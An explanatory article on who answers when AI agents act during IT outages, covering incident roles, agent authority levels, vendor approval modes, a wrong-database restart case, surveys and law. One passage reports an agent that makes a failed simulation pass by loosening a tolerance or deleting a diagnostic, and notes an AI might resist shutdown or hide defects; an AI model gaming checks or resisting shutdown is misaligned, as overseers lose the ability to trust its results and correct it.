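# Human accountability for AI actions in operational incidents

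## How operational incidents are run and where AI agents now act

Human accountability for AI actions in operational incidents concerns who must answer when an AI system does damage while working on a failing computer service, and who must put the damage right. An operational incident is a period in which a service fails, or is credibly about to fail, the objectives its operators have set for it, such as when a payment page times out for an hour or an intruder gets into a customer database. Companies that run online services have long handled incidents with rotas of engineers and agreed roles, and now use AI agents for part of the work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent built on a language model as a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and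 repeats. In an incident, an agent can read logs, name a likely cause, propose a repair and, in some products, carry it out.

### One outage, from alert to closure

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automating operations work, uses a payment service as an example. A new release keeps objects in a memory cache with no size limit. Memory fills up, the program keeps stalling to free some of it, and payments slow down. Checkout pages that get no reply try again, and the extra traffic slows payments further, until the service misses its service-level objective (the company's target for speed or availability) and customers abandon their orders.

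An automatic alert reaches the on-call engineer, whose turn it is to respond at any hour. She confirms that the problem is real, judges how bad it is and declares an incident. The response then follows a pattern that software companies took from the Incident Command System. Fire agencies in California developed that system in the 1970s, after several agencies had fought wildfires without a common chain of command. Google described its version in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, and PagerDuty, which sells alerting software, publishes the guide its own staff use.

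A single incident commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns work and makes the final decisions during the incident. In Google's scheme, the commander also holds every unassigned role, so the on-call engineer may start out doing all of them. PagerDuty's commander, by contrast, leaves reading logs and running commands to others, and outranks everyone on the call, including executives. An operations lead does the hands-on work with a small team, and under Google's rules only that team changes the system during the incident. Two people who repair the same service without telling each other can easily undo each other's work. A communications lead keeps staff and customers informed; PagerDuty splits this job between an internal liaison and a customer liaison. The service owner, here the payments team, answers for the service before and after the incident and supplies people who know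 how it works.

The operations lead might begin by restarting the stalled program. Payments speed up for a while, but the cache still has no limit, so memory starts filling again. The restart also erases the memory contents that would have shown what was filling it. As Zhao and colleagues point out, operational actions change the evidence available for later decisions. Deployment records then point to the new release, and the commander agrees to a rollback to the previous version, which removes the cause. The incident stays open until recovery is complete, meaning that the service meets its objective again and its backlog has returned to an acceptable level. The commander then closes the incident and the service owner arranges a review, which should produce a lasting improvement, such as a test that catches caches without limits.

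Zhao and colleagues divide this sequence into six stages: detecting an abnormality, triaging the alerts (grouping them and sending them to an owner), localising the fault, diagnosing its mechanism, mitigating it, and learning from it. AI systems can help at several of these stages, but some of their mistakes do much more harm than others. A bad ranking of suspected causes wastes an engineer's time, while a bad rollback can prolong the outage or start a second one.

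### Who does the task, who answers and who pays

Suppose the rollback does go wrong. The old version cannot read some payments that the new one recorded, so it charges 400 customers twice. The engineer was responsible for running the right command against the right system, and she did. The service owner is accountable for the outcome and must explain why the team shipped a release that it could not safely reverse. The owner also bears the consequences inside the company, even though nobody on that team ran the command. The commander is accountable only for the decision to roll back, given the evidence available at the time. The company is legally liable to the customers, who paid it and can claim their money back from it whichever employee made the mistake.

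People often ask "who was responsible?" without separating these, which does little harm when one person built the service, runs it and owns the business. In a large company, they fall to different parties. If an agent had run that rollback, the company would still owe the refunds and management would still want an explanation from a person, but it would be less obvious which person.

The word "remediation" causes similar trouble. Engineers usually use it to mean repairing the system with a restart, rollback or patch. Lawyers and customers use it to mean making good the harm, which here means telling 400 people what happened and returning their money. A ticket marked "remediated" can therefore mislead, because the engineers may finish the repair in ten minutes while the company may need weeks to make good the harm. The wider sense is more useful for questions of accountability because it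 covers everything the company owes after harm: containing it, restoring service, telling those affected, compensating them and preventing a repeat. The technical repair alone is a fix or, in incident research, a mitigation.

### Five levels of authority

How much an agent changes the way an incident is run depends on what it may do without being asked. Zhao and colleagues sort systems into levels by authority, which they define as the strongest behaviour a system performs without a new human decision. The level does not depend on the model's size, its fluency or the number of cooperating agents. The last column of the table below applies each level to the payment outage.

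| Level | What the system may do | What people must do | In the payment outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that someone supplies | Interpret the output and act on it | Ranks the payment service as the likeliest culprit |
| L1, copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action | Suggests a rollback after comparing the incident with older ones |
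| L2, read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries | Approve the conclusions and every change | Looks at memory, then at recent deployments, and names the release |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare or execute one bounded action that a person has explicitly approved | Authorise that action | Prepares the rollback and runs it once the approver agrees |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions that people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | Rolls back at once, because a standing policy covers the case |

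If an agent is a system that chooses its own next query or action, agents begin at L2. A system can use several models and still be L1. Zhao and colleagues give that rating to a panel of specialised models that discuss a failure and vote on its cause, because the panel works only on evidence that someone gives it.

At L3, the system gains write access, which lets it change the running service. Read-only systems are safer, but they can still do harm through the people who trust them. One failure mode in the survey is automation bias, in which an engineer accepts a fluent but uncertain diagnosis with little checking. A very short review time is a warning sign. An L2 agent that confidently blames the wrong release can lead to the wrong rollback, just as an agent that runs the command itself can, although with the L2 agent a person has a chance to stop it.

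The human decision comes earlier at each higher level. At L1, the engineer decides every step. At L3, the approver judges one proposed action during the incident. At L4, someone decided for a whole class of cases days or months before, and the current incident may not resemble the ones they had in mind. This is why Zhao and colleagues require heavier safeguards at the higher levels. L3 requires stated preconditions, a preview, approval and a way to roll back. L4 requires fixed limits on permitted actions, a trial on a small part of the system first (a "canary"), a check that the action worked, and a kill switch.

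### What researchers have tested

Zhao and colleagues then audited 22 language-model systems from the research literature, grading each by what it did in its evaluation rather than what its designers intended. Fourteen were copilots at L1. One of these suggested causes and repairs for more than 40,000 incidents at Microsoft, using only each incident's title and summary. Six were read-only investigators at L2, including RCAgent, which engineers at Alibaba Cloud built into a working diagnostic process. None was at L3, and the other two, both at L4, had write authority.

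Nissist works from written troubleshooting guides. It executes the steps it has tools for and hands the others to the on-call engineer. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, which did not analyze rollback. STRATUS is a team of agents that can undo its own repairs, and it comes with a guarantee that it will not leave the service worse off than before. The guarantee assumes that nothing else is changing the system at the same time, that undoing an action restores the earlier state, and that the risk of each action is bounded. STRATUS was tested on interactive benchmarks, but the guarantee was never measured in production. The first assumption is the most worrying in practice. Several people are usually tempted to change the system during a real outage, which is why Google has a rule that only the operations team may do so.

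Neither system has what Zhao and colleagues treat as the top grade of evidence, a forward-looking comparison in production that measures both recovery and side effects. Twelve of the 22 entries in their survey report deployment or a user study, but the fact that people use a system is little evidence that outages end sooner or do less damage. Most of this evidence also concerns advice and investigation rather than action. Zhao and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that testing a system that acts exposes production to the errors the test is trying to measure.

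Such evidence is hard but possible to get. In the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the only top-grade result came from Narya, an older system not built around a language model. Narya predicts failures and tries to prevent them using a small set of actions on virtual machines, and its developers tracked the outcomes in production for fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strong result to the narrow set of actions and the safety conditions. The result supports careful automation of a few well-understood repairs, but it is only weak support for using a general-purpose agent with a command line.

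The audit does not measure commercial use. It covered peer-reviewed papers and identifiable preprints found in academic databases up to August 2026, and excluded claims that appeared only in marketing. A company could regularly run an L4 agent without appearing in the audit, and L3 systems may be in use even though none appear in the literature.

### What current products allow

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, put its own agent at L3. AWS (2026) made DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, the agent starts investigating on its own when a ticket or a monitoring alert arrives, then proposes a mitigation plan with steps to resolve the incident, validate success and revert a change if needed. At first, people had to carry out the plan. Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change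 operations (agent actions)*, a test on the blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, that the agent became able to make changes on 25 August 2026.

The agent has no standing permission to use that power. The customer must first switch the feature on and give the agent a role, which is a set of permissions that caps what it can do. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made permission set, covers every service except a short list that mostly handles identities, credentials and accounts, so the effective limits come from other controls. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent pauses before an elevated action until it receives a decision to approve or reject. The AWS user guide that Takayama quotes says that approval yields temporary credentials for that operation alone, and only if the operation is on AWS's list of supported actions. Some operations stay off limits even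 with approval. For instance, the agent will not delete resources, because AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials.

In a test, Takayama broke a demonstration system by deleting the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and planned to restore the rule. Its role allowed this, but it could not make the change because the operation was not on the supported list. In a second scenario, with a missing network route, he approved the proposed change, the agent made it, and the application recovered. Two staged faults prove little about reliability, but they show that approval is one of several requirements for the agent to act, and that a team may find out during an outage that a person has to apply the fix.

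As of June 2026, the documentation for Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running), describes two modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for someone to approve or deny it, while in Autonomous mode it acts at once and reports what it did. Earlier Microsoft documentation said that anything the agent did on a user's behalf needed the user's approval, so the rules have loosened. Review mode matches L3. Autonomous mode only loosely resembles L4, which Zhao and colleagues reserve for reversible actions inside a fixed envelope. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, so its envelope is as wide as the permissions the customer has granted. Customers can add checks before or after particular tool calls. If they grant broad permissions and add no checks, the agent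 can act without approval, as in L4, but lacks L4's safeguards.

Microsoft calls Review the default, and a new agent does start in Review. But an incident response plan, which governs how the agent handles a given kind of incident, defaults to Autonomous, and the agent-wide setting applies only where a plan has no mode of its own. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so a team that accepts the default on a production response plan goes against that recommendation. The company also suggests watching the agent in Review for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that people consistently approve. That seems reasonable for a restart that comes up every few days, but a team can learn very little from a month of approvals about a failure that happens once a year.

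Review mode also shows the Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent sends emails and posts to Teams channels without approval, based on its own reasoning and the instructions in the response plan, unless the customer has added a control. In the payment outage, those messages are the communications lead's job, and a wrong one to customers is hard to retract.

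Both vendors have since moved further towards having people decide in advance what agents may do. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), AWS launched AWS Ops Agent at its December conference as a successor to DevOps Agent that can also review changes before they reach production. The approval rules described above are those of the older product, so a buyer should check the rules for the new one. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, Marc Brooker, a vice-president at AWS, described the company's general approach to agents as keeping people "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", meaning that managers define beforehand what an agent may do. Microsoft had announced a similar line of agents, called Autopilot, on 17 November. Setting an agent's limits in advance is the human duty at L4, the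 level at which Zhao and colleagues found two language-model systems and no controlled evidence of outcomes in production.

In the supervised modes, account permissions determine who can approve an agent's changes. Microsoft lets only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role approve a change, and AWS refers to an "operator". Neither title corresponds to a role in the incident. The administrator on shift may not be the incident commander or a member of the payments team, and may approve a restart while the operations lead is halfway through a rollback.

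## Who should answer for an agent's action

Suppose an online retailer's checkout fails at 2 a.m. because its order database, which runs on a group of machines called a cluster, has run out of connections. The on-call engineer asks an AI agent to investigate. The agent correctly concludes that a restart would clear the stuck connections. But it takes the cluster's name from a service catalogue that is a month out of date, and that name now belongs to the cluster that stores customer accounts. An administrator on shift receives a one-line request and approves it after twenty seconds, and the agent restarts the wrong database. The restart logs out every customer and erases a minute of changes not yet saved to disk, including 60 gift cards customers had paid for. Checkout stays down for another half hour.

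The customers should clearly get their gift cards. It is harder to say who should explain the restart and take the consequences. The agent has no job to lose and no money to pay with, so the people and companies around it have to answer for the restart.

### Seven candidates and four questions

The engineer asked for an investigation, not a restart. The approver had the right permissions but was not on the database team or involved in the incident response. The incident commander was on the phone to the payment provider and did not know about the request. The agent owner had connected the agent to the catalogue and allowed it to propose restarting any cluster. An executive had decided that one approval was enough for a restart, and had cut the night rota from two engineers to one when the retailer introduced the agent. The retailer is the deployer. The vendor sold an agent that did not check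 whether the cluster it was about to restart was the one in the alert.

To decide who should answer for the restart, it helps to ask who could have prevented it, who knew enough to see the danger, who gained from handing the work to an agent, and who can repair the harm.

| Candidate | Prevent it? | Know enough? | Gain from it? | Repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who invoked the agent | Only by doing the work herself | Knew about the outage, not the old catalogue | A little less work at night | Can help restore the databases |
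| Approver | Yes, by refusing | Saw one line of text | Hardly | No |
| Incident commander | Yes, by barring changes without her consent | Did not know of the request | A faster recovery, if it works | Can direct the technical repair |
| Agent owner | Yes, by narrowing the permissions | Knew the permissions and could have checked the catalogue | Credit for a useful tool | Can restrict or withdraw the agent |
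| Executive | Yes, by requiring a second check | Knew the policy and the staffing | A smaller wage bill | Controls money and staff |
| Deployer | Yes, through any of its staff | Yes, but in pieces across several teams | Yes | Yes, including the gift cards |
| Vendor | Partly, by building in a comparison | Knew the product, not the retailer's systems | Fees | Can fix the product for every customer |

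Prevention and knowledge mainly bear on blame, because an engineer who could not have known that the catalogue was wrong does not deserve blame for it. Gain matters even if nobody did anything wrong. The retailer saves a second engineer's wages every night, and it would be odd for customers to bear the cost when something goes wrong. Ability to repair determines who must act first, because someone has to reissue the gift cards long before anybody has agreed whose fault it was.

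The retailer is the only candidate with a strong answer in all four columns, but its knowledge was scattered. The database team knew that it had moved the orders database, the agent owner knew that the agent read the catalogue, and nobody put the two facts together. A company can pay compensation for that kind of failure, but it has to rely on particular people to explain it.

### The responsibility gap

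The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can be blamed for what some machines do. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible because they assume the operator can predict and control it. If the machine does not work as its maker specified, they hold the maker responsible instead. Matthias pointed out that a machine that learns from its surroundings keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Neither the operator nor the maker can predict what it will do, even in principle, so neither has the control that blame requires. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm they do.

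The wrong-cluster case is a poor example of this gap because its causes were ordinary (an old catalogue, broad permissions and an approval request with little detail), and people could have found and fixed each of them beforehand. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas the language model inside a typical agent stays the same between incidents unless someone updates it. The model's behaviour is hard to predict mostly because nobody can test it on every combination of logs, alerts and notes it might receive.

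A harder version of the case does fit. Suppose that the catalogue is right, the permissions are narrow and the approver carefully reads a convincing explanation. The agent still picks the wrong cluster, as it does once in ten thousand restarts, for reasons that nobody can reconstruct. Blaming any of the seven candidates would be unfair, which leaves a gap in blame. Someone can still be accountable, because people can owe an explanation or a payment without having done anything wrong. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog essay, describes a proposal from a group at Harvard to sort AI agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent.

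A common reply to Matthias is that responsibility moves to whoever chose to delegate, because they accepted the risk even if they could not foresee the particular accident. A manager who sends an untrained driver out in a lorry is still responsible for a crash whose details she could not predict. Donna Wilczek, a product chief at the software company Basware, takes a similar view in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On her account, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision she is actually able to make.

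But companies rarely delegate in one decision. Here, the engineer delegated an investigation that night, the agent owner had delegated restarts months earlier, and the executive had encouraged both. Each can shift responsibility to another. The engineer also had little choice, since the executive had removed the colleague who might have helped her. The reply therefore works best against the people who set the agent's powers and could have set them differently, here the agent owner and the executive. In the once-in-ten-thousand version, neither deserves punishment, but both still owe an explanation and have to decide whether the agent should keep running.

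### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases in which people blame the wrong person for an automated system's failure. It compares the system's human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew for them. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' errors.

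The approver is the obvious crumple zone in the database case. The line "Restart approved by the administrator on shift" would be accurate in an incident summary, but it would mislead almost everyone who read it. She could have refused, so she passes the prevention test in a narrow sense. But nothing in the request gave her a reason to refuse, and she knew that checkout was losing sales while she decided.

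Some evidence suggests that workers already end up in this position. SmarterArticles summarises a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of these jobs, an AI system made the consequential decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers stayed answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority had moved to the system. The study shows that the pattern exists in ordinary office work. It cannot show how common the pattern is among on-call staff, because the sample was small and chosen for contrast, and nobody in it was handling an outage.

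An approver can also be a much weaker safeguard than she looks on paper. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, gives a formula for the chance that a mistake gets past both the system that makes it and the checker who should catch it:

chance of escape = (average error rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases. If they fail independently, it is zero, and a company can multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. Ghanem notes that if a person reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view, her view is no longer independent of it.

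Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 90% of outages are easy. In these, the agent names the wrong cluster 1% of the time, and the approver misses 5% of its mistakes. In the other 10%, the cluster names are confusing, the agent is wrong 31% of the time, and the approver misses 55% of its mistakes. Averaged over all outages, the agent's error rate is 4% and the approver's miss rate is 10%. Multiplying these averages gives 4 bad restarts per 1,000 requests, but the true figure is 17.5, because the agent and the approver are both least reliable on the same outages. An executive who relied on the averages would greatly overestimate how much control the approver had.

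This does not excuse every approver. If approvers never answered for anything, there would be little point in requiring their approval. People do become careless. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment in which managers at companies that already treat AI as an employee checked work less closely when they thought an AI "team member" had produced it. The approver should answer for what she could see and do at the time. If the request had stated that 40,000 customers were connected to the accounts database and that the alert concerned a different database, approving it in twenty seconds would have been a serious failure.

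### The deployer, the vendor or everyone

One way to protect the approver is to hold the deployer fully responsible. The retailer chose the agent, connected it to production and kept the savings, and it can insure itself against the losses. Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, told ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but a business that lets an agent into its own systems cannot simply blame the supplier for the result. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, who said he is not a lawyer, predicted that liability would fall on companies rather than on the AI provider or a single employee, unless the employee was grossly negligent.

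This rule is good for customers, who should not have to work out the retailer's internal arrangements before they get their money, but it is less good as a complete answer. If the retailer pays for everything, the vendor has less reason to build the comparison that would have stopped the restart. A refund from the company's general budget may also cost the agent owner and the executive nothing, and they would then learn very little from the accident even though they could have changed the permissions.

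One reason to hold the vendor accountable is that it knows how the agent behaves across hundreds of customers, while the retailer sees only a handful of incidents a year. If the agent often trusts old catalogues, the vendor is likely to notice first and can correct the fault for everyone at once. The vendor also takes a fee for each customer that relies on the agent. However, it had never seen this retailer's catalogue and had not chosen the agent's permissions. With both the AWS and Microsoft agents, the customer grants the access. A vendor that had to pay for every bad restart would either forbid restarts or charge careful customers more to cover careless customers' mistakes. It is fair to hold the vendor much more accountable if the agent would have made the same mistake with an accurate catalogue and sensible permissions.

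Since several parties contributed, it seems natural for them to share responsibility. Speaking to IT Brew, Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly recommended a collaborative model, in which a company works out beforehand how things could go wrong and who is accountable for each failure. Assigning accountability is essential, because parties who share responsibility can easily end up waiting for one another to speak. SmarterArticles cites a framework from the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a responsibility cascade, in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an automated workflow.

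SmarterArticles also reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts about this problem in September 2026. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed that governance which treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. The article about the panel recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that deploys it, so that responsibility stays shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because putting a name on a form is far easier than making shared responsibility work across several organisations, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first.

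The tension is smaller if each person answers for their own decisions instead of a share of the outcome. Nobody can say whether the agent owner was 30% or 40% responsible for the restart, and the figure matters little. But the agent owner can explain why the agent could restart any cluster, the executive can explain the single approval, and the vendor can explain the missing comparison. The incident commander has the least to explain in this case because nobody told her about the request, but she should say whether she had set any rule about who could change the system. One of these people still has to collect all the explanations and make sure they fit together. The agent owner is best placed to do this because only her role connects the permissions, the catalogue and the vendor.

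### Accountability acts around the agent

The positions so far concern who should face consequences after an incident. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, considers how the prospect of consequences affects decisions beforehand. An engineer about to restart a database knows that she could lose her access, reputation or job if she is careless. An agent has nothing like this at stake. After an accident, people can retain the model with new restrictions, retrain it or switch it off, but these are repairs to a component and put no pressure on the agent's choice when it was made. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around the agent, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

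His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that shows something is wrong. A scientist who did that would know that she might later be held responsible. The agent may predict that the change will hide a problem and still make it, if the people who set up the agent rewarded it for finishing. Training can make such shortcuts rarer, but the agent still has no future of its own that the consequences could harm.

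One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device accountable either. Society regulates the makers and holds the operators liable, and that seems to be enough. DeBardeleben accepts much of this and agrees that the deployer must be liable, but he objects that liability mostly applies after the harm. It determines who pays for the gift cards, but it doesn't stop a restart at 2 a.m. unless the threat of paying has already led the retailer to adopt narrow permissions, independent review and a way to reverse mistakes. He also considers giving AI systems something to lose, so that penalties might deter them, but notes that such a system might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

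DeBardeleben probably overstates how much fear of consequences would have helped in the database case. A tired engineer who trusted the same catalogue could have restarted the same wrong cluster, however much she valued her job. Deterrence works better against shortcuts than against honest mistakes, and DeBardeleben himself says that the pressure is often weak and not always fair. He may also have merely renamed ordinary operations safety. He grants that the controls he wants are ordinary, and a minority of experts would take that as a reason not to treat agents as a special case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% of an earlier panel thought that holding agents accountable needs new management approaches. The 25% who disagreed warned that such "AI exceptionalism" could distract from holding people accountable.

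Both sides can accept DeBardeleben's main practical point that if consequences cannot influence the agent's choice, they have to influence the people who decide what the agent can do. The retailer's managers should focus less on why the agent chose that cluster and more on why one system supplied both the proposal and all the evidence for it. DeBardeleben recommends that the process that proposes an action never be its only approver or auditor. At the retailer, a person approved the restart, but everything she knew about it came from the agent.

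### Whom managers would blame

Business leaders have not settled the question either. The best-known figures on blame come from a survey by the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania and GBK Collective, a market research firm. Wharton published the study on 13 October as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), titled *The Adaptive Advantage*. It covered 1,416 leaders and employees in the United States, according to the press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026). The release's key findings do not include the question about blame, and the answers became known mainly through news reports.

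Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports on a study that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for an agent's serious mistake. About a quarter each chose the agent's user, the user's manager and the risk team. About one in ten blamed the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure. *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, as saying that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, the most common answer is that they have never thought about it.

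These answers look rather strange when applied to the database case. A quarter of the leaders would hold the engineer accountable, though she asked only for an investigation. Another quarter would hold her manager accountable, who may have had nothing to do with the agent. A risk team might have reviewed the policy, but it doesn't usually grant permissions or connect catalogues. The reported answers don't include the approver or the person who configured the agent. Yet Báo Hà Tĩnh also reports that 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve first, while 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. It isn't clear what responsibility the managers who rely on an approver think she has.

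Other surveys, of different groups, have produced different answers. *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (Estado de Minas, 2026) reports that three in four senior IT executives at large American companies expected IT leaders to take the blame if an agent exposed data, broke policy or harmed a customer. That was more than twice the share who would blame the vendor. Six in ten also said that IT had never formally approved most of the agents their companies were using, so many of them expect to answer for systems they did not choose. Workato, which paid for the survey, sells software for controlling agents and so benefits from that worry. Ordinary workers seem even less certain. In a survey by the software company Asana, reported by Startups Magazine, 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator, while 39% said that nobody was responsible or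 that they did not know who was.

These are all opinions about blame, and a majority would not hold the engineer responsible for a catalogue she had never seen. But the disagreement is dangerous, because people who expect someone else to answer for the catalogue have little reason to check it. The confusion extends to company leaders. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer in which only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI. Among board members the figure was 53%, so boards may be more confident about the arrangements than the executives who have to work with them.

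### What the law assumes

The law more consistently holds that an AI system cannot take the blame itself. Ghanem lists accountability among the functions that must stay with people and argues that current governance rules do not let them delegate it. The best-known test is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia interpreted this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that claim and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

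Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, uses the case to argue that companies cannot delegate accountability to an algorithm. That is a sensible reading, but the decision carries limited weight because the tribunal handles small claims and its rulings do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave out information. A company whose agent restarts a database would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for the result, because the company had to give the agent permission to restart it.

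California has put the principle into a statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a customer sued the retailer in California, neither the retailer nor the vendor could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

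Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, notes that they can also present evidence that others were at fault, so the retailer could point to the missing comparison and the vendor to the old catalogue. The statute does not make anyone liable without fault. California's general rule, which the bill's summary restates, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. An old catalogue and unlimited restart permissions look like a lack of care. In the once-in-ten-thousand version, where everyone was careful, a plaintiff who had to prove negligence could still lose. Matthias's gap would then remain in law, although a customer who paid for a gift card could rely on the contract instead.

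The European Union narrows the gap by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a retailer that built its own agent could face these claims directly. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if a defendant fails to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company could therefore lose a case because it kept poor records of what its agent did.

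The directive would help few people in the database case. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The retailer could not use it to recover lost sales from the vendor and would have to rely on its contract, which may limit what the vendor owes. Customers who lost only an hour of shopping would have no claim under the directive either. They might have one if the restart had destroyed family photographs they had stored with the retailer.

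The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets duties that regulators enforce, and it does not by itself compensate anyone. Its main rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, such as large data centres, but exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts databases for an ordinary online shop would almost certainly fall outside the category. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

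Those duties are still a useful guide to what legislators expect of a deployer. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Naming an approver is not enough to meet that last requirement. If the Act covered the retailer's agent, the fact that the approver had only one line of text to go on and no knowledge of the databases would be evidence against the retailer.

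## Naming an accountable owner for each agent

The retailer in the database case had listed an owner for the agent, but she had moved on to other work after setting it up. Nobody had told her to check that the catalogue stayed accurate or given her time to do it.

A company can complete an ownership record for each agent before the agent goes live. The record names the owner and states what she must know, what she can change and who takes over when she is away. The ownership record is separate from the decision record, which logs the agent's inputs and actions during an incident.

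### What goes in the record

The example below is for an agent that restarts services and scales them (adds or removes machines as traffic changes). The names and figures are fictional.

| Entry | Restart-and-scale agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | OPS-014, live since 2 March |
| Purpose | Restore web services that have stalled or run short of capacity |
| Agent owner | Joan Tilley, platform operations manager |
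| Deputy | Marek Dudek, senior engineer, with the same powers if Tilley does not answer within ten minutes |
| Executive | Chief technology officer, who sets the night rota and the budget |
| Systems touched | Can change 38 web services whose owners have agreed; reads monitoring data and the service catalogue |
| Off limits | Databases, payments, customer logins and its own permissions |
| Authority level | L4 for restarting one machine at a time or adding up to 20; L3 for removing machines |
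| Changing permissions | Tilley can narrow them alone; widening them also needs the security team and the affected service owner |
| Stopping the agent | Tilley, Dudek, the on-call engineer or the incident commander; only Tilley or Dudek can switch it back on |
| Paying for repairs | Tilley can spend £25,000 per incident on machines, specialists and vendor support |
| Next review | 1 September, or sooner after an incident, a new model version or a new data source |

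"Systems touched" should cover everything the agent reads as well as everything it can change. The retailer could have listed every cluster the agent could restart and still missed the old catalogue.

Tilley can narrow the permissions alone because the worst likely result is that engineers have to do some restarts by hand. If she widens them too far, the agent could take down a service. For a similar reason, several people can stop the agent, but someone who understands why it was stopped should decide when it runs again.

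Companies can easily forget to give an agent's owner a budget for repairs. After a bad restart, Tilley might need a database specialist at emergency rates, or extra machines to carry the traffic during the repair. If she has to wake a finance director for approval first, customers wait longer. Her budget covers only the technical repair, and the company owes customers their refunds even if she has spent all of it.

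### Choosing the owner

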